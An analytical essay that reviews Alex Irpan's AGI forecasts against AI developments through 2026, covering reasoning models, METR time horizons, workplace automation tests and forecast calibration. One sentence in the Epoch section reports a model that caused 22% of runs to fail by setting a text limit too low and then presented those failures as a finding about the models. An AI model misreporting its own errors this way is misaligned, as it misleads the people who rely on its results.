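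Irpan's worry about unsupervised learning outside language proved wrong within about two years. Irpan (2022) wrote about DALL·E 2, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which turn written descriptions into pictures, and about new papers that did the same for sound, video and 3D objects. In *Diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2023) judged that diffusion models, which refine a whole picture gradually instead of drawing it piece by piece, had completely taken over image, audio and video generation.

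Image generators learn from captions, which are a kind of label, but people had mostly written those captions for other purposes. Irpan attributed the generators' success to the amount of human work already online, and he could think of few other areas where billions of people had posted material for free.

The way this happened fits his 2020 scenario less well. He had imagined that one architecture, the Transformer used in GPT-3, would handle text, images and sound, and that research would converge on a few methods that scaled. Instead, the breakthrough in images came from what he called "an entirely different paradigm", while language models kept producing text one piece at a time. Some convergence followed, and by 2024 he could point to Gemini and GPT-4V, which handle images as well as text.

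His generous assumption that a larger model needs little extra data also proved wrong. In 2022 DeepMind trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and it outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. Developers had been giving their models too little data, so his fourfold figure was probably too low. Irpan guessed in 2024 that this had barely affected what models could do, but he had seen no figures because the labs now kept them secret.

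Irpan judged himself too harshly on the cycle of products, revenue and hardware. He wrote in 2024 that everything he had thought unlikely had come true. But in 2020 he had called growing demand for hardware "not just plausible, but likely to be true". He had only thought it unlikely that every step in the scenario would work.

Willison (2026) quotes an announcement in which Anthropic reported run-rate revenue above $47 billion. Run-rate revenue is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this implies about $3.9 billion in a month. The same announcement covered a $65 billion funding round. In Irpan's scenario, companies earn a net profit after paying for training. A company that still raises this much from investors has not shown that revenue from its products can cover the next round of hardware.

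### The 2024 bets

Irpan's January 2024 view of reinforcement learning (RL) went out of date fastest. He preferred to spend extra compute on pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) or on more supervised examples, and saw RL as something a lab turned to after doing both.

By September OpenAI had released o1. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* (Wiblin, 2026) names o1 and its successor o3 as the first reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in 2025. Karpathy cites R1 for examples of the problem-solving strategies that models develop by themselves when trained on verifiable rewards, such as breaking a calculation into steps. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this kind of RL is a standard part of training models like the one behind the coding tool Claude Code. *LLM Training Demystified*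 (tw93, 2026) goes further and argues that pretraining no longer separates the leading models, though a personal blog is weak evidence of what labs do in private.

Irpan was writing about better algorithms, but the change may have come more from better rewards. His 2018 essay was a better guide to what happened. It listed conditions that make RL easier, including practically unlimited experience and a clear reward that the program can't game. His example was a system that designed neural networks. It needed only about 12,800 attempts, compared with millions in other settings, because each design's measured accuracy gave it a precise and meaningful score. Maths and coding puzzles meet much the same conditions, since a model can attempt them endlessly and a computer can check the answers. Irpan had identified the right kind of problem six years before o1, but he did not apply the idea to language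 models in January 2024.

The same training method partly supports his bet on model-generated data. In October 2022 he was not convinced that models could learn from their own outputs, and thought that doing so might be as hard as building human-level AI. Fifteen months later he expected it to work. Models trained on verifiable rewards do learn from their own attempts. But Irpan had pictured dialogue judged by another model, and the clearest success has come in tasks where results can be checked automatically, which are closer to the games in which self-play already worked.

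Irpan was confident that search would work in principle but had doubts about how much compute it would need. He cited MuZero, a DeepMind program that used 16 chips for training and 1,000 for playing against itself in each board game. He called this about a hundredfold increase, although 1,000 is only about 62 times 16. Reasoning models do use extra compute to answer, but o1 does so by writing a long chain of thought, whereas AlphaGo ran a separate search program over possible moves. The benefit may also be limited. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* says in a heading that inference scaling, the use of more compute at answering time, "wasn't as big as believed".

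In December 2024 Irpan admitted that he had missed a clue. He had read and liked Andy Jones's paper on Hex when it came out. The paper showed that training compute could be traded for compute during play, but Irpan failed to "fully roll out the implications", which he supposed was part of why he was writing about o1 and not building it. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher whose talk reminded him of the paper, said the success of similar methods had not been obvious at the time. But Irpan already believed in scaling and knew how much of one kind of compute could replace the other. Even so, that January he had described search as a way to use up spare compute if better ideas ran out.

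In the same post, he also predicted that people would get used to waiting longer for answers to hard questions, and by 2026 programmers were giving agents large, long tasks. He thought an AGI trained mostly on supervised examples would be 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the aims its developers intended, than an equally capable one trained mostly by RL and search. This prediction can't be tested yet because nobody has built either system.

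### Which way his errors lean

When Irpan was wrong, he more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. He expected instruction following, image generation and the return of RL to be harder or slower than they were, and in 2022 he doubted that models could soon learn from their own outputs. The main exception is transfer learning, which he admitted in 2020 had been slower than he expected. He tended to be too hopeful about specialised research methods and too doubtful about simple ones that used a lot of compute and data.

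Several of Irpan's wrong predictions come from one belief, that new abilities would need more new ideas than they did, so they are closer to one large error than to four or five separate ones. He corrected part of this error in a 2024 post by giving compute more of the credit. In the same post he made a similar mistake about RL, this time because he expected the existing method of pretraining and examples to remain the best use of extra compute.

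His own review is also not a neutral sample, because he said in August 2023 that he wanted to revisit his 2020 post partly to brag about the many things he had predicted correctly. But he also reported his worst miss, and he gave himself less credit than he deserved on the hardware cycle.

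## What the record says about his calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this directly takes many forecasts with known outcomes. But Irpan attached a probability to very few of his specific predictions, and the first of his AGI dates, 2028, is still ahead.

### What 2028 can settle

If 2028 passes without AGI, even that will be weak evidence about Irpan's calibration. He gave that outcome a 90% chance, and a bolder forecaster who put AGI by 2028 at 30% would have given it 70%, so it would favour Irpan's figure by only 9 to 7. If AGI does arrive by then, that will be stronger evidence, favouring the bolder forecaster by 3 to 1.

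If 2028 arrives without AGI, Irpan should still lower his later figures. His January 2024 forecast gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 25% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. Removing the first 10 percentage points leaves 90, so the chance by 2035 falls to 15/90, or about 17%, and the chance by 2045 falls to 40/90, or about 44%. His median would move a year or two later. If he wrote in 2029 that he still saw a 25% chance by 2035, he would be raising his forecast by half, even though the stated figure had not changed.

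### AI at the end of 2026 against his definition

No AI system meets Irpan's definition at the end of 2026. How far off they are depends heavily on the kind of work.

They come closest in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

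A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR times people who are new to the code, and 80,000 Hours suggests that someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. The horizon is also the task length at which models succeed only half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, they always complete about a third of tasks that long, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest.

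The growth rate should be discounted less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't undercut the recent growth, because above 30 minutes each doubling of task length added roughly the same amount of difficulty.

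Results from ordinary work are much weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such company data with extrapolations from METR's results. He estimated that the extrapolated horizon at 80% success, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. It therefore corresponds to about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

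Those minutes probably exaggerate the weakness. If OpenAI's two figures describe similar agents, success falls only from 80% to 46% while the tasks get about fifteen times longer, so length can't be the main cause of failure. Some real tasks may be vague, depend on knowledge the agent lacks, or be impossible for anyone, and a few of those are enough to shorten an 80% horizon. But a worker has to handle vague tasks too, so Irpan's definition includes most of what METR's cleaner tests leave out.

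Models are particularly weak at judgement. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its employees, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, a model set the text limit for other models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Three weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though Anthropic's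 Claude Fable 5.2 now averaged 82%.

That result is partly due to how Epoch chooses its tasks. In October it had dropped a basic charting task because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try. A test that drops every task AI has mastered will always show AI failing, just as Irpan's definition of AGI would never be met if its list of jobs were constantly updated.

Freelance work provides a more stable measure. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index measures the share of real projects, from architecture to video editing, that an AI completes as well as the paid professional did. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than the one Epoch tested in November. That is a fast rise, about sixfold, but the model still fell short on about five in six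 projects.

All of this work happens on a computer, but Irpan's definition of AGI also includes physical work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) used an easier definition, matching most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and still called the newest Claude only "almost" AGI.

AGI by 2028 would require models to become reliable at messy office work and robots to manage most manual trades. Irpan expects general-purpose robots to come later than software agents.

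Software progress alone could make a much shorter timeline believable, but the physical requirement is the best reason to think Irpan's 10% was high enough.

### What his revisions reveal

Irpan's revisions provide a second test, which can be applied before AGI arrives. A calibrated forecaster's probability will change as evidence comes in, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If Irpan could foresee that next year's evidence would probably raise his estimate, he already had a reason to raise it.

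The same principle limits how often large moves should happen. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, then later raises some of those chances to 50%. About half of the events in the raised group should happen. Only about 10 of the 100 events should happen in total, so the raised group can have no more than about 20 members, or one in five. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general rule in 1939. A probability that starts at *p* and has no predictable drift has at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching a higher value *q*.

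Irpan's chance of AGI by 2045 rose from 10% to 50% in five years. A calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% would reach 50% at most one time in five. This is weak evidence against the 2015 forecast, and 2045 is the year that makes that forecast look worst. The table applies the same limit to other years, assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI between his percentiles.

| AGI by | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | How often a calibrated forecaster would make such a move, at most |
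|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 7% | 10% | about 70% |
| 2040 | 8% | 33% | about 25% |
| 2045 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 64% | about 80% |

His 2024 revision was smaller. It raised his probability of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%. A well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 40% chance of ever rising to 25%.

In 2020, Irpan diagnosed his own mistake under the heading "I Should Have Been More Uncertain", and the numbers support him. Most of the problem was that his 2015 forecast put 40% of his probability in the five years from 2045 to 2050. If he had kept his median at 2050 but given AGI a 10% chance by 2035 instead of 2045, his chance of AGI by 2045 would have been about 39%, and a later rise to 50% would have been unremarkable.

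Besides being overconfident, Irpan may have put his dates too late. The surprises he listed went in both directions, but in both 2020 and 2024 he widened his forecast only towards earlier dates. A reader told him in 2020 that his probability for the next fifteen years was too low, and his next revision raised it. If outsiders can predict which way a forecaster will revise, the forecast is biased in the opposite direction, but one correct guess is weak evidence that he does this habitually.

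Irpan revised one forecast twice, which is limited evidence of how well calibrated he is. His probabilities for different years also rise and fall together, so the rows of the table are not separate tests. Both revisions reflect much the same surprise, that larger models could do more than he had thought. Other forecasters were surprised by this too, so it is useful to compare their revisions with his.

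### Did the whole field move?

Other forecasters were mostly predicting something slightly different. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a stricter threshold than Irpan's 95%. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That change could come before or after AI can do nearly all work.

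| Forecaster | Years of the two forecasts | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 2015 and 2020 | 2050 | 2045 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 and 2022 | 2061 | 2060 |
| Cotra | 2020 and 2022 | 2050 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 and 2023 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Irpan | 2020 and 2024 | 2045 | 2045 |

Definitions can matter more than any of these shifts. In 2023, AI Impacts asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the answer about tasks, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. Small gaps between Irpan's dates and anyone else's therefore mean very little. Changes in each forecaster's dates over time are more informative, because each kept roughly the same question.

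Those changes suggest that Irpan revised his forecast earlier than most of his profession. He brought his median forward by five years in 2020, while the survey median barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The survey median then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, when the researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Irpan published almost the same dates a few months later, 2028 and 2045, so by 2024 his forecast was typical of the field.

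Irpan was not the only forecaster who later moved a 2020 forecast earlier. Cotra's report on how much computation AI might need came out within weeks of his post and gave a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040 and raised her chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. By Ville's rule, a calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%. Her record is less awkward than Irpan's because her first forecast was more spread out.

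Language models changed many minds in late 2022. *Updating my AI timelines*, by a forecaster who had become known for expecting a long wait, gave a new, earlier median of about 2047 for world output growing by more than 30% a year. ChatGPT had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier than he had thought. He also cited the fact that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates, though he said he had allowed for the bandwagon effect. Some forecasters were therefore partly copying one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

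Since then, forecasts have moved in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Months later, after METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Davidson (2026) made what he called a strong update towards shorter timelines in *Updates from METR report*. Irpan published no new percentiles during this period.

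Cotra's latest revision suggests that a forecaster who has been too slow before can easily overcorrect. In January 2026 she expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had switched to harder tasks by then.

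In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He has graded them every January since, whereas Irpan's readers must wait until 2028 for a single result. Many of Brooks's predictions have a year before which he says the event won't happen. For example, he expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, three years after Irpan's median for AGI. He also predicted that AI's next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later judged that it had arrived in 2023 with large language models. That grade is generous, since those models are themselves a form of deep learning.

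### Two readings of a practitioner's record

One explanation of this record is that hands-on research taught Irpan a lot about how methods work but misled him about how long progress would take. He knew in 2018 which conditions made reinforcement learning succeed, and the training of reasoning models later fit those conditions well. His forecast dates started late and moved earlier, partly because he had overlooked how quickly research tools improve.

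A kinder view is that he corrected himself sooner than most researchers and explained his mistakes. He also never claimed much precision.

The kinder view better fits the timing of his 2020 revision. If daily frustration with robots had fixed his dates, he should have been among the last to revise them, but he did so before the surveyed researchers. The kinder view can't excuse the 2015 forecast, though, because someone who thinks their dates are rough doesn't put 40% of their probability into one five-year period thirty years away. His later forecasts look more like those of someone who knows how uncertain his dates are, but he still has a milder habit of moving them earlier a little at a time.
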